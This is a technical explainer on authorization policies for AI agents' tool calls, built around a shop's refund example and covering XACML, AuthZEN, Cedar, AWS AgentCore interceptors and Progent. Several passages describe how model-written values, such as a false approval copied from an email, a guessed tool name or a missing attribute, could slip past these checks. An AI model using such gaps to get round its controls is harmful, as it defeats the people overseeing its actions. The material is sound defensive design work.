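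A value can pass both tests and still be false. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls, and all five came from one banking task. In that task, the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The user was the right person to choose whom to pay, and the number did come from the user, so tracing its source could not reveal the deception. A shop can avoid this risk by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so there is no account number to forge.

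## How XACML represents an agent and its user

A rule has to specify who may supply an approved sum in order to refuse a false approval, and it has to refer to the agent separately from Maya in order to apply the agent's ceiling. Rules written in XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, can do both. XACML is an XML-based policy language from OASIS, an industry standards body that approved the first version in February 2003. Version 3.0 followed in 2013, and OASIS published the corrected text in 2017 as *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01*.

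### Requests, rules and combining algorithms

An XACML request is a list of attributes grouped into categories. Besides subject, resource, action and environment, the shop can add its own categories, such as one for the task record. Each attribute has an identifier, one or more values and, optionally, an issuer.

A rule has an effect, either "Permit" or "Deny", and two optional tests. The target selects the requests that the rule covers, and the condition can use arithmetic, dates, sets and other functions. A rule returns its effect if the request passes both tests, and "NotApplicable" if it fails either one. (Errors produce another result, "Indeterminate".)

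A policy is a group of rules, and a policy set is a group of policies or other policy sets. The author of each group chooses a combining algorithm, which turns the members' results into one:

| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny if any member denies |
| Permit-overrides | Permit if any member permits |
| First-applicable | The result of the first member that applies |
| Only-one-applicable | The result of the one policy that applies; an error if several do |
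| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any member permits, otherwise deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny if any member denies, otherwise permit |

Rules 1 and 2 of the refund policy are alternatives, so deny-unless-permit suits them. The checks on Maya and the agent must both pass, and deny-overrides doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the agent requests a $180 refund on an order worth $180. Rule 1 permits it for Maya. A rule that permits the agent to refund up to $150 returns "NotApplicable" because its condition failed. Deny-overrides then finds one permit and no denial, so the refund goes ahead.

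The shop can prevent this by putting each check in its own policy with deny-unless-permit and combining the policies with deny-overrides. The agent's policy then denies the $180 refund, and that denial decides the result. The shop should also use OASIS's "deny-biased" enforcement point, which allows access only on an explicit permit. The standard doesn't define what a basic enforcement point does when no policy applies.

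### Obligations

An obligation is an action that the enforcement point must perform when it enforces the decision, such as logging a refund. XACML 3.0 has no standard list of obligations, so the policy's author and the enforcement point's developers have to agree on what each one means. An enforcement point must refuse access if it doesn't understand an obligation attached to a permit or can't carry it out. XACML also has "advice", which is similar except that the enforcement point may ignore it.

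If Maya's refunds require a log entry and the agent's require a message to the team lead, both requirements should apply. Deny-overrides ensures this because the decision point has to evaluate every policy before it can return a permit, and it passes on the obligations of each policy that permitted the request. With permit-overrides, it may stop as soon as Rule 1 permits the refund, without returning any obligation attached to Rule 2.

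Obligations can also carry values from the request. The decision point could return "pay $120" with its permit, and the gateway could pay that amount without reading the tool call again. This would prevent the gateway and the tool from interpreting the same amount differently.

### Five kinds of subject

XACML allows several subjects in one request. OASIS gives the example of a large financial transaction that needs approval from more than one person. It defines five subject categories, whose identifiers date from version 1.0:

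| Category | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Access subject | The entity that initiated the request, first in the chain | Maya |
| Intermediary subject | An entity that the request passed through | The support agent |
| Recipient subject | The entity that will receive the result, if different from the access subject | Colleagues who read the agent's reply in a shared channel |
| Codebase | The code that generated the request | The agent's software |
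| Requesting machine | The computer that initiated the request | The server that runs the agent |

Each definition is only a sentence or two long, and an agent could plausibly belong in three of the categories:

- **Access subject.** The agent initiated the tool call, while Maya only typed a sentence. This category suits a nightly stock check, which has no user. For Maya's refund, it would leave no obvious place for her.
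- **Intermediary subject.** Maya's request came first and passed through the agent. But a relay normally passes on the request it received, whereas the agent chose the function and the amount.
- **Codebase.** The agent's software did generate the call. OASIS suggests recording where the code came from and who signed it, but a signature on an agent's software reveals little about what its language model will write.

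For the refund, the best arrangement is probably to make Maya the access subject and the agent the intermediary, and to record the model and its version under the codebase. The standard doesn't require this. If the gateway's developers put the agent under the codebase but the policy's author writes a rule that reads the agent's ceiling from the intermediary, the rule will get no value.

XACML also has no built-in rules for intermediaries. A request can identify the agent, but the policy's author has to write every restriction on it. A policy that tests only the access subject returns the same decision whether or not an agent is involved.

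XACML handles chains of agents less well, because a request may contain only one block of attributes per category, except under an optional extension for making several decisions at once. If the support agent passes the refund to a payments agent, both are intermediaries and their attributes share a block. Their ceilings of $150 and $500 become an unordered collection of values, which XACML calls a bag, and the policy can't match each ceiling to its agent. It can still require the amount to be within every ceiling in the bag. But if the support agent's $150 ceiling is missing, the bag contains only $500, and a $400 refund passes. The shop could avoid this by defining separate categories for the first and second intermediaries.

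### The refund policy

The following policy set uses a shorthand much shorter than XACML's own syntax. In it, `@` means "accept this value only from". The identity provider is the service that logs Maya in and issues the tokens.

```
idp    = "login.shop.example"     (identity provider)
orders = "orders.shop.example"    (order database)

policy set "agent refunds"        deny-overrides
  target: action.id = "refund"

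  policy "user"                   deny-unless-permit
    permit if action.amount <= resource.order_value @orders
          and action.amount <= access-subject.refund_limit @idp
    permit if action.amount <= resource.approved_sum @orders

  policy "agent"                  deny-unless-permit
    permit if action.amount
              <= intermediary-subject.refund_ceiling @idp

  on permit: log access-subject.id and intermediary-subject.id
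```

This permits a $120 refund on order 4471 and denies the $180 refund on the other order. The check on the task record could be a third policy that uses the shop's own category. Maya's refund button needs a separate policy set because her own requests contain no agent ceiling, so the "agent" policy would deny them.

### What the Issuer field proves

In XACML's own syntax, the `@` sign corresponds to a field called `Issuer`. If a rule names an issuer, the decision point uses only values with exactly that issuer name. Otherwise, it accepts values from any issuer.

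Suppose the gateway turns every argument of a tool call into an attribute, and the model has copied the email's false approval of $140 into `approved_sum`. If the rule doesn't specify an issuer, the bag of approved sums contains $140, and both policies permit the refund. If the rule specifies the order database as the issuer, the bag is empty because the database holds no approval, and the "user" policy denies the refund.

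The `Issuer` field can name the source that has authority over an attribute, but the decision point can't verify that source because it only compares two strings. OASIS leaves trust between the components to other mechanisms. The gateway therefore has to check the token's signature, or query the order database itself, before filling in the issuer's name. If it copied that name from the tool call, the model could attribute its $140 to "orders.shop.example".

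A rule can read a value from an XML document in the request, such as a copy of the order, and this kind of lookup has no `Issuer` setting. If a request already includes the current time, the component that prepares requests for the decision point must use that time instead of supplying its own. A gateway that let a tool argument through as the current time would therefore allow the model to keep using an expired task record.

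### Delegating the right to write policy

XACML has a companion specification, the Administration and Delegation profile, that lets one person give another the right to write policy. Despite its name, it isn't about an agent that acts for Maya.

Suppose the shop's security office lets the support manager set refund limits of up to $200. The manager writes a policy that gives Maya a limit of $200 and names the manager as its issuer. Before relying on this policy, the decision point checks whether an administrative policy allows the manager to issue policies for this kind of request. If the administrative policy also came from someone with delegated authority, the decision point repeats the check until it reaches a policy that the shop trusts outright.

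The shop could adapt this to agents by letting Maya issue a policy that allows the support agent to refund up to $120 on order 4471. But the agent would make the request as the access subject, with its own permission, and the request wouldn't need to mention Maya. The decision point would check whether Maya may write such a policy, but not whether she may make the refund. If the shop later cut her limit to $50, the agent could still refund $120 unless the administrative policy also depended on her current limit.

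Another companion specification, the Related and Nested Entities profile, is more useful for describing agents. It lets an attribute's value be another entity with its own attributes, so each agent's spending ceiling would stay with that agent. A request could describe the payments agent, with its $500 ceiling, and link it to the support agent, with its $150 ceiling, which would in turn be linked to Maya. The shop would still have to name these links and write rules for them, because the profile has no built-in "acts for" relationship that restricts access.

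### The cost of expressiveness

An XACML rule can also evaluate a policy separately for the user and the agent. The `access-permitted` function runs the whole policy again with one category of attributes replaced. A rule could use it to permit a refund only if the policy would also permit the same refund with the agent as the access subject. But the second evaluation may reach the same rule and start a third, so the policy's author must add a test to stop the loop. OASIS warns that such loops could overload the decision point.

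The language is also very long-winded. In the standard's first example, a policy with a single rule lets anyone with a company email address do anything to any resource. It takes 39 lines, and a request to test it takes another 30. In the refund policy, a reference to Maya's limit alone would look like this:

```
<AttributeDesignator
  Category="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:subject-category:access-subject"
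  AttributeId="https://shop.example/refund-limit"
  Issuer="login.shop.example"
  DataType="http://www.w3.org/2001/XMLSchema#integer"
  MustBePresent="true"/>
```

`MustBePresent` controls whether a missing value counts as an error. Rule 1 needs several such references, and functions that extract a single value from each bag and compare them. The length makes mistakes easy to overlook. If the policy's author forgets the `Issuer` line, the policy is still valid, but it accepts a refund limit from any issuer.

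The shop may also want proof that an agent can never refund more than its ceiling. This is easy to see in the refund policy above, because every permit requires the "agent" policy to permit too. Proving such properties with a general tool would be much harder, because XACML policies may use custom functions, custom combining algorithms and nested evaluations. A shop can make its policies easier to analyze by avoiding these features, but then it gets little benefit from much of the language.

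A draft of XACML 4.0 from OASIS would make policies shorter. It merges policies and policy sets, replaces the nested structure of targets with a single true-or-false expression, and allows short names in place of long identifiers. Obligations and advice become two kinds of "notice". The draft still supports several subjects in different capacities, but none of its listed changes concerns the relationship between an agent and its user. Committee Specification Draft 01, dated 9 September 2024, was at an early stage and still contained template instructions to its editors.

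### AuthZEN and its single subject

AuthZEN, a project of the OpenID Foundation, standardizes the messages between enforcement points and decision points, but not the policy language. A shop could therefore keep its gateway and replace the policy engine behind it. The foundation's members approved the main specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, as Jordan reported in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026).

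*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a request as one subject, one action, one resource and an optional "context" for circumstances such as the time. The decision is true or false. This is much simpler than XACML, but it has no obvious place for a second subject.

The working group's answer for agents is COAZ (short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), a way of converting other systems' requests into AuthZEN's format. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, announced a general framework and a version for MCP in July 2026, both still drafts. In their example, the user is the subject and the agent's identifier goes in the context. The agent's request for a $140 refund might become:

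```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "maya@shop.example"},
  "action":   {"name": "issue_refund",
               "properties": {"amount": 140}},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "4471"},
  "context":  {"agent": "support-agent", "approved_sum": 140}
}
```

The context contains both the agent's identifier, which comes from the token, and the approved sum, which comes from the model. The example by Tulshibagwale and Olivier also combines an agent identifier from the token with a case number from the tool call. AuthZEN has no standard equivalent of XACML's `Issuer` field, so the decision point can't determine from the request which values the model wrote. The shop could add a property that records each value's source, or leave out the approved sum and have the decision point get it from the order database.

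A tool's description can specify the conversion. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) explain in an earlier draft of *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* that this helps the model choose suitable arguments. It also shows an attacker which arguments affect the decision. A gateway that accepts these descriptions from an outside server lets that server determine most of the facts the policy uses. The draft requires at least part of the subject to come from the token, but the resource can come entirely from the tool's arguments. A shop should therefore review each conversion along with the tool.

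Another drawback of putting the agent in the context is that some engines may ignore it. Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance*, points out that AuthZEN requires only five fields: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. Engines that store relationships, such as those modelled on Zanzibar, may use only these fields. An engine that reads only these fields would treat the agent's request as Maya's own.

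In a companion draft from August 2026, Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Binding for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes two separate requests when an authorization server exchanges Maya's token for one that the agent can use:

| Subject | Action | Resource | What the decision point decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Issue an access token by exchange | Refund service | Whether such a token may exist for Maya |
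| Support agent | Issue an access token by exchange | Refund service | Whether the agent may obtain such a token |

The authorization server issues the token only if the decision point permits both requests. It then checks the requested permissions against Maya's access alone. Every engine can take the agent into account this way, but neither request names both the agent and Maya in its required fields. If the agent may obtain tokens for the refund service, these two checks would let it obtain one for any user who is allowed to have one. A rule that the agent may work for support staff but not for the payroll office still needs an engine that reads the context, where Maya's token can list who may act for her.

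Not every engine can use these requests to enforce a refund limit, either. Gazitt's general profile treats amounts as optional information when the server issues a token and leaves their enforcement to later checks, so the shop would still have to check each refund. Both documents are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

AuthZEN is also weaker than XACML on obligations. An AuthZEN decision can include them in a free-form field, but an enforcement point that can't interpret that field may still allow access. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists a draft profile that would require enforcement points to carry out every obligation.

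Another draft (OpenID Foundation, 2026) deals with requests that need approval first. In its example, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a set threshold. The decision point denies the payment but indicates that someone could approve it. The agent submits an approval request and keeps a reference to that request. After a manager approves, the decision point evaluates the policy again, and the payment goes ahead only if the new decision is a permit.

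For the $140 refund on order 4471, a manager's entry in the order database would make Rule 2 match on the second evaluation.

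## Cedar and policy checks at the tool gateway

AuthZEN doesn't prescribe a policy language, so the shop could write its refund rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar policies are much shorter than XACML policies and easier for software to analyze. AWS also has a gateway for AI agents that uses Cedar policies to allow or deny each tool call.

### How Cedar decides

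*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets four goals for its policy language. The language should express common access rules, allow quick access decisions, help policy writers avoid mistakes, and let software prove facts about a policy. The first goal conflicts with the other three because features that make a language more expressive tend to make it slower and harder to analyze. Cedar therefore has no general loops, and a policy can't contact other services or store anything.

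A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource, and a context, which holds other facts such as the time. The principal, action and resource are "entities", which can belong to groups. The application supplies the entities' attributes.

Each policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`. Next comes a scope, which selects the principals, actions and resources that the policy covers, and then optional conditions marked `when` or `unless`. Cedar evaluates the relevant policies and applies one rule:

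allow ⇔ at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` matches

Cedar denies any request that matches no policy, and a single matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`. Cedar always combines policies this way, regardless of their order, whereas XACML lets policy writers choose among several combining algorithms.

Cedar keeps no state, so the same request with the same data always gets the same decision, but Cedar also can't count refunds. If the agent requests a $120 refund on order 4471 twice, both requests pass unless the server sends Cedar a record of the first. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. AWS's gateway now also accepts Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier calls.

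### How fast Cedar is

In March 2024, Cutler and colleagues published a speed comparison of Cedar 3.0.1, OpenFGA, and Rego 0.61.0, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. They wrote the access rules for three applications in all three languages and generated 100,000 random requests for each dataset size.

| Application | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
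| Document sharing, based on Google Drive | 28.7× | 60.4× |
| Code hosting, based on GitHub | 34.4× | 80.8× |
| To-do lists | 35.2× | 42.8× |

These ratios probably overstate the difference a shop would see. All the researchers did the work at AWS, and the tested versions are now more than two years old. OpenFGA ran with an in-memory store that its developers intend mainly for debugging. The test applications also depend on nested groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA support directly but policy writers have to program in Rego. Rego scaled much better when the application worked out group memberships in advance, and the refund policy has no groups.

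In the document-sharing example with the most data, the median check took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. These absolute times matter less for agents, because a language model takes far longer than either to write a tool call. *ARACDE* (2026) measured about 1.6 milliseconds per check when a database used a separate Cedar service, and the time was almost the same with 10,000 policies as with 10.

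### The refund policy in Cedar

Suppose the shop runs Cedar behind its own gateway. Maya is the principal and order 4471 is the resource. The gateway puts the requested amount, the agent, the task record and the time in the context. The policy below covers only refunds made through an agent, because Maya's own refund button uses a different action.

```
// Rule 1
permit (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
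when {
  context.amount <= resource.value &&
  context.amount <= principal.refund_limit
};

// Rule 2
permit (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
when {
  resource has approved_sum &&
  context.amount <= resource.approved_sum
};

// Agent's ceiling
forbid (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > context.agent.refund_ceiling };

// Task record
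forbid (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
unless {
  resource == context.task.order &&
  context.amount <= context.task.max_amount &&
  context.now < context.task.expires &&
  context.task.refunds_made == 0
};
```

The checks on the agent and the task have to be `forbid` policies. In Cedar, one matching `permit` is enough to allow a request unless a `forbid` also matches, so a third `permit` for refunds of up to $150 would let the agent refund $150 on an order worth $20. The policy above allows a refund only if Rule 1 or Rule 2 matches and neither `forbid` does. This gives the same decisions as checking Maya, the agent and the task separately.

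### One tool call through Amazon's gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway connects them to tools over MCP. AWS announced policy checks for the gateway in December 2025, with *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*. As AWS's *Policy Overview* explains, a refund call goes through these steps:

1. The gateway makes the user named in the token's `sub` claim the principal. The token's other claims, such as a role, become "tags" on that principal.
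2. The tool's name becomes the action, and the gateway itself becomes the resource.
3. The tool's arguments go into a record called `context.input`.
4. Cedar evaluates the policies, and the gateway forwards the call only if the decision is "allow".

For Maya's refund, the Cedar request would contain these values:

| Value | Place in the Cedar request | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's identity | `principal` | Token issuer |
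| Maya's role | Tag on `principal` | Token issuer |
| Tool | `action` | Model |
| The shop's gateway | `resource` | Gateway |
| Order number | `context.input.order` | Model |
| Amount | `context.input.amount` | Model |
| Time | `context.system.now` | Gateway |

A rule for this gateway might be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
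  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>")
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

AWS's examples compare claims only as text, so this rule ties the $200 limit to Maya's role instead of reading the number from her token. The resource is now the gateway, not the order, which creates a larger gap. Cedar receives the order number only as an argument and has no order value or approved sum to compare with the refund amount, so this rule alone would permit a $200 refund on an order worth $120.

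The gateway also has a log-only mode, which records each decision but blocks nothing. It is useful for testing new policies, but the shop must remember to switch to enforcement.

### Tools the agent never sees

When an agent requests the gateway's list of tools, the arguments of any future call are still unknown. Cedar can evaluate the policies with those values left open, which is called partial evaluation. If the result is "deny" for all possible arguments, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. Under the rule above, the gateway would list the refund tool for Maya's agent, because some amounts are allowed, but not for an agent working for a warehouse clerk.

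Hiding tools from an agent mainly reduces mistakes, because the model has fewer wrong tools to choose from. AWS argues that it removes a whole class of risk, since an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists, but a model could guess a tool's name or read it in an email. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the data company Redpanda, points out that hiding a tool is not enough if the agent can still call it. AgentCore also checks every call, so it would still deny the call if an agent guessed the name.

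Redpanda's commercial system can also add a policy's limit on an argument to the published description of a remaining tool, so Maya's agent could see a maximum of $150 in the refund tool's description.

### Signed and model-written values in one rule

In AWS's example discount policy, a customer gets a bulk discount if their tier is "Platinum" and the order has at least 50 items, none of them limited editions or seasonal specials. The tier comes from a signed token, while the model writes the quantity and the product types. The rule works if the call places an order for the stated quantity. If the tool instead applies the discount to an existing order, the quantity is only the model's claim, and the model can get the discount for a single item by writing "50".

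Cedar does not mark who supplied a value. Its schema lists the attributes that a policy may use and records, for example, that a quantity is an integer. In the shop's policy, Rule 1 compares the model's amount with a limit from Maya's token and a value from the order database. Suppose an engineer wrote `context.approved_sum` in Rule 2 instead of `resource.approved_sum`, and the gateway copied tool arguments into the context. The policy could still be valid, but a false approval from the model would now count.

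XACML's `Issuer` field lets a rule name the source it requires for a value, though the decision point only compares names. A Cedar policy author has to tell the source from where the value is stored. The shop could reserve one part of the context, such as `context.model`, for tool arguments and keep the server's facts elsewhere. A reviewer could then search the `permit` policies for that name and check whether each value determines what the call does or is merely a claim of fact.

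Cedarling, a Cedar-based engine from the open-source Janssen Project, comes closer to XACML. It can place each token in the context under a name that includes the token's issuer and type. Unlike an XACML decision point, it validates the token first, so a token named this way has already been checked. This approach covers only facts that arrive in tokens, not those in the order database.

### Interceptors that add attributes

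The shop can supply the missing order value with an interceptor, a program that the shop writes and the gateway runs before Cedar evaluates the call. The interceptor receives the body of the request and can return a changed version, according to AWS's *Types of interceptors*.

*Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, by AWS employees, describes such a design. An insurance company wants to keep users in the European Union from opening individual claim records through an agent. The interceptor looks up the user's location and writes it into the tool's arguments as `geography`. A `forbid` policy then blocks the call if `context.input.geography` is "EU".

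This puts a fact from the company's records in the same place as the model's own arguments. In the example, the interceptor replaces any location the model wrote. If it filled in only missing values, a model-written value such as "US" would remain. The same would happen if someone detached the interceptor, as the example's deployment script does temporarily. The policy would still read the same field, but the value would come from the model.

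For the refund, the interceptor has to remove values as well as replace them. Suppose the model requests a refund of $140 on order 4471 and copies the false approval of $140 from the email. The interceptor should look up the order, write its value of $120 into the arguments, and delete the approved sum, because the database has no approved sum for the order. If the interceptor wrote only the values it found, the false approval would stay in the arguments.

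AgentCore's design makes this mistake easier to make. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it builds the schema from the inputs that each tool declares. For a policy to use `approved_sum`, the shop would presumably have to declare it as an input of the refund tool, which could lead the model to fill it in. A second kind of interceptor, which edits the gateway's responses, could remove the field from the tool description that the agent sees.

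The interceptor also needs to know which task a call belongs to. The agent's software could send the task record's number in a header, but the IT company Classmethod warns in *[Tip] Tried passing custom headers to the AgentCore Gateway interceptor* that such headers are suitable only if nobody can alter them on the way. A trusted proxy could set the header and discard any value the agent sent.

An interceptor can also change the amount or the order number, so the shop has to protect the interceptor's code as carefully as the policy. Cedar Analysis, a tool that checks policies mathematically, can't examine that code.

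### One principal for two parties

A Cedar request has only one principal, but the refund policy needs facts about both Maya and the agent. The version above makes Maya the principal and puts a reference to the agent in the context, so `context.agent.refund_ceiling` reads the agent's attribute. As with intermediaries in XACML, any policy that doesn't mention the agent treats the agent's request as Maya's. Putting the ceiling in a `forbid` policy helps because the ceiling then limits every `permit` policy that engineers add later.

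The shop could also make the agent the principal and put Maya in the context. *OpenKedge* (2026), a system for controlling changes that agents make, takes the agent as principal. One of its rules forbids an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from updating a record that a human operator has changed within the past hour. This arrangement suits rules mainly about agents, but every rule about Maya's role or limit would then have to refer to the context.

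A third approach is to send Cedar two requests, one with the human as principal and one with the agent as principal, and require both to pass. Rules about a particular pairing of human and agent still need a request that names both.

Millstone and colleagues use two sets of policies instead. The owner of the data writes one set, which determines the most that any agent may do. The other set belongs to a particular agent and can only restrict it further:

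allowed(owner, agent) ⊆ allowed(owner)

An agent with no policies of its own gets everything the owner's policies allow. Redpanda's platform therefore determines the agent's identity instead of letting the agent choose the name in its request. Otherwise, the agent could escape its restrictions by giving a different name.

They tested a simplified version of the system on simulated copies of two business applications, with four models whose prompts already contained rules for handling data. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. Failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, down from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points. The system also removes protected fields from what tools return, so these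 results don't show how much the two sets of policies contributed.

AgentCore leaves fewer choices. With an ordinary login token, the principal is the user, and the shop can't define a new type of entity for agents. The agent's name therefore has to arrive as a claim in Maya's token. AWS describes a login service that adds an employee's department to the token, and the shop's could add the agent in the same way. A second policy would then apply the ceiling:

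```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>")
unless {
  principal.hasTag("agent") &&
  principal.getTag("agent") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 150
};
```

If the agent logs in with an AWS account role instead of a user's token, the principal has no tags. Cedar could then get facts about Maya only from `context.input`, and an interceptor would have to write them there.

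### Progent and Rego

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the general policy language with a short list of rules about tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first list from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For each change, a solver (a program that can prove logical statements) checks whether the new list would allow any call that the old one didn't. Progent immediately applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions, but expansions need approval. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of changes needed approval. The protection depends on who approves expansions. The shop could send them to Maya or refuse them all, but Progent can also approve them automatically, which would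 let an attacker's request through. The rules don't cover users, so something else would have to turn Maya's role into a $200 limit.

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, is more flexible than Cedar. A request is a document with whatever structure the shop chooses, so a rule can compare the amount with `input.user.refund_limit` and `input.agent.refund_ceiling` without making either party the principal. But Rego has no built-in rule that a prohibition overrides a permission, so the policy writer has to add that logic, and a mistake in it could let the agent exceed its ceiling. Open Policy Agent can load policies and data together in a signed bundle. The signature protects the files it covers, as *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) explains, so it protects refund limits if the shop keeps them in the bundle. It doesn't cover the request, where a model-written approval would arrive.

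### How a restriction gets lost

A correct policy can lose its restrictions before it reaches the service that acts on it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system correctly records the summary and the recipient in a structured policy, but when the system issues a credential for the mail service, it reduces the policy to "may send mail". The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also send the summary to Bob, or any other document to Alice. Each component has followed its own rules, and checking the credential more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the restrictions.

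Zhou and Zhang express what should hold as a containment condition:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement P, and ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects they allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example by replacing an email address with "Alice". In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "send the summary to Alice", but the credential also allows "send the summary to Bob", which is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails.

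The controls may be stricter than the policy, in which case they block some useful work but never let the agent exceed what the user approved. They also don't all have to be in the credential. The shop could keep the general mail credential at the gateway and add a Cedar rule that requires `context.input.to` to be Alice's address. To restrict the content, an interceptor could compute a fingerprint of the message, and Cedar could compare it with the fingerprint of the approved summary.

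Even this could fail if the mail tool accepts a `cc` argument that the rule doesn't mention. The call would be addressed to Alice, and Cedar would correctly allow it, but Bob would get a copy. To test the condition, the shop needs to know everything the tool can do with its arguments. Zhou and Zhang add that software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool's effects are in a sufficiently simple logical form, α leaves out no possible effect, and the tool can't act through a route that the controls don't cover.

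### Declaring what a tool does

Zhou and Zhang suggest writing an "effect contract" for each tool operation. It would list the resources that the operation may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change in other systems. For the refund tool, the contract might be:

```
issue_refund(order, amount)
  reads:    the order and its payment record
  pays:     amount, to the card that paid for the order
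  sends:    a confirmation to the customer
  changes:  the order's refund status
```

Before a call, the gateway could fill in the arguments and compare the call's effects with the approved policy. If Maya had approved a refund but no message to the customer, the gateway would detect that the call would also send a confirmation email before the tool sent it.

A contract that lists effects the tool can't produce makes the gateway block legitimate calls. One that omits a real effect is more dangerous because the gateway could allow a call the user never approved. Contracts can also become outdated. If the payment company starts sending customers' details to an outside fraud-checking service, the tool's name and arguments stay the same, but each refund now discloses personal data. The shop would have to update the contract and decide whether existing approvals still cover the tool.

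Few tools currently declare even the format of their results. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 measurement of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234, or about 13%, had an output schema. Such a schema lists the fields a tool returns but not its effects, such as whom it emails or what it changes. For most outside tools, the shop would therefore have to write the effect contract itself, using the documentation, the code if it is available, and tests of what the tool does.

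## What happens when an attribute is missing

The shop's Cedar `forbid` policy enforces the agent's $150 ceiling by comparing the refund with `context.agent.refund_ceiling`. If the gateway fails to supply that value, Cedar can't make the comparison and skips the policy. The agent can then issue a $180 refund when Maya asks for one on a $180 order.

### Attribute hiding and monotonicity

A user may also leave out an attribute on purpose to get a more favorable decision. Crampton and Morisset (2012) call this an attribute hiding attack in *PTaCL*. In their example, company A lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor, company B. A person who works for both can read the file by hiding the job at B.

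A policy is monotonic with respect to missing information if leaving something out never gains access. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call such a policy "resistant". If a request q is a set of attribute values and P(q) is the decision, then for every q and every smaller request q′ ⊆ q:

P(q′) = permit ⇒ P(q) = permit

A policy may grant an incomplete request only if it would grant the complete one. Griesmayer and Morisset point out that attributes also go missing for innocent reasons, such as a transmission error or an expired certificate.

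Suppose that the shop flags accounts under investigation for fraud and forbids agents to refund them:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
when { context.account_flagged };
```

Maya asks the agent to refund $120 on order 4471, and the refund passes every other check.

| Flag in the request | Rule 1 | Fraud rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Permit | Matches | Deny |
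| False | Permit | Doesn't match | Permit |
| Missing | Permit | Error, so Cedar skips it | Permit |

If the account is flagged, removing the flag turns a denial into a permit, so the policy is not monotonic.

### How Cedar treats a missing value

According to Cedar's documentation, a policy whose conditions produce an error has no effect on the decision. This is safe for a `permit` policy, because if Maya's refund limit is missing, Rule 1 grants nothing. For a `forbid` policy, it removes a restriction. Writing the condition with `unless` doesn't fix this by itself. The shop forbids any refund unless it matches the task record, but if the request contains no task record, Cedar skips that policy too, and the $140 refund on the wrong order goes through.

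Cedar's designers decided against denying every request that produces an error, because an application that works with 100 policies might suddenly deny everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. Cedar does list the failed policies alongside its decision, so the shop's gateway can refuse a refund whenever a `forbid` policy has failed. This brings back some of the risk the designers wanted to avoid, but Cedar evaluates a policy's conditions only for requests within the policy's scope, so an error in a rule about refunds would block refunds but not address changes.

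A policy writer can prevent the error with Cedar's `has` test, which checks whether an attribute is present. The result depends on where the test goes:

```
// A missing flag counts as "not flagged"
when { context has account_flagged && context.account_flagged }

// A missing flag counts as "flagged"
unless { context has account_flagged && !context.account_flagged }
```

The `when` version still permits the refund, and now Cedar reports no error that the gateway could act on. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses this form to block a suspended user. The rule applies only when the token contains that user's username, so it wouldn't block a request whose token has no username. The rule is therefore safe only if the login service always includes a username in the token.

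Cedar can also check policies against a schema that marks each attribute as required or optional. The validator rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without a `has` test, but it would accept either version above. It assumes that the application will supply the required attributes. According to Cedar's guide to validation, this check happens when the shop loads its policies. The shop has to check requests separately, with tools that Cedar provides.

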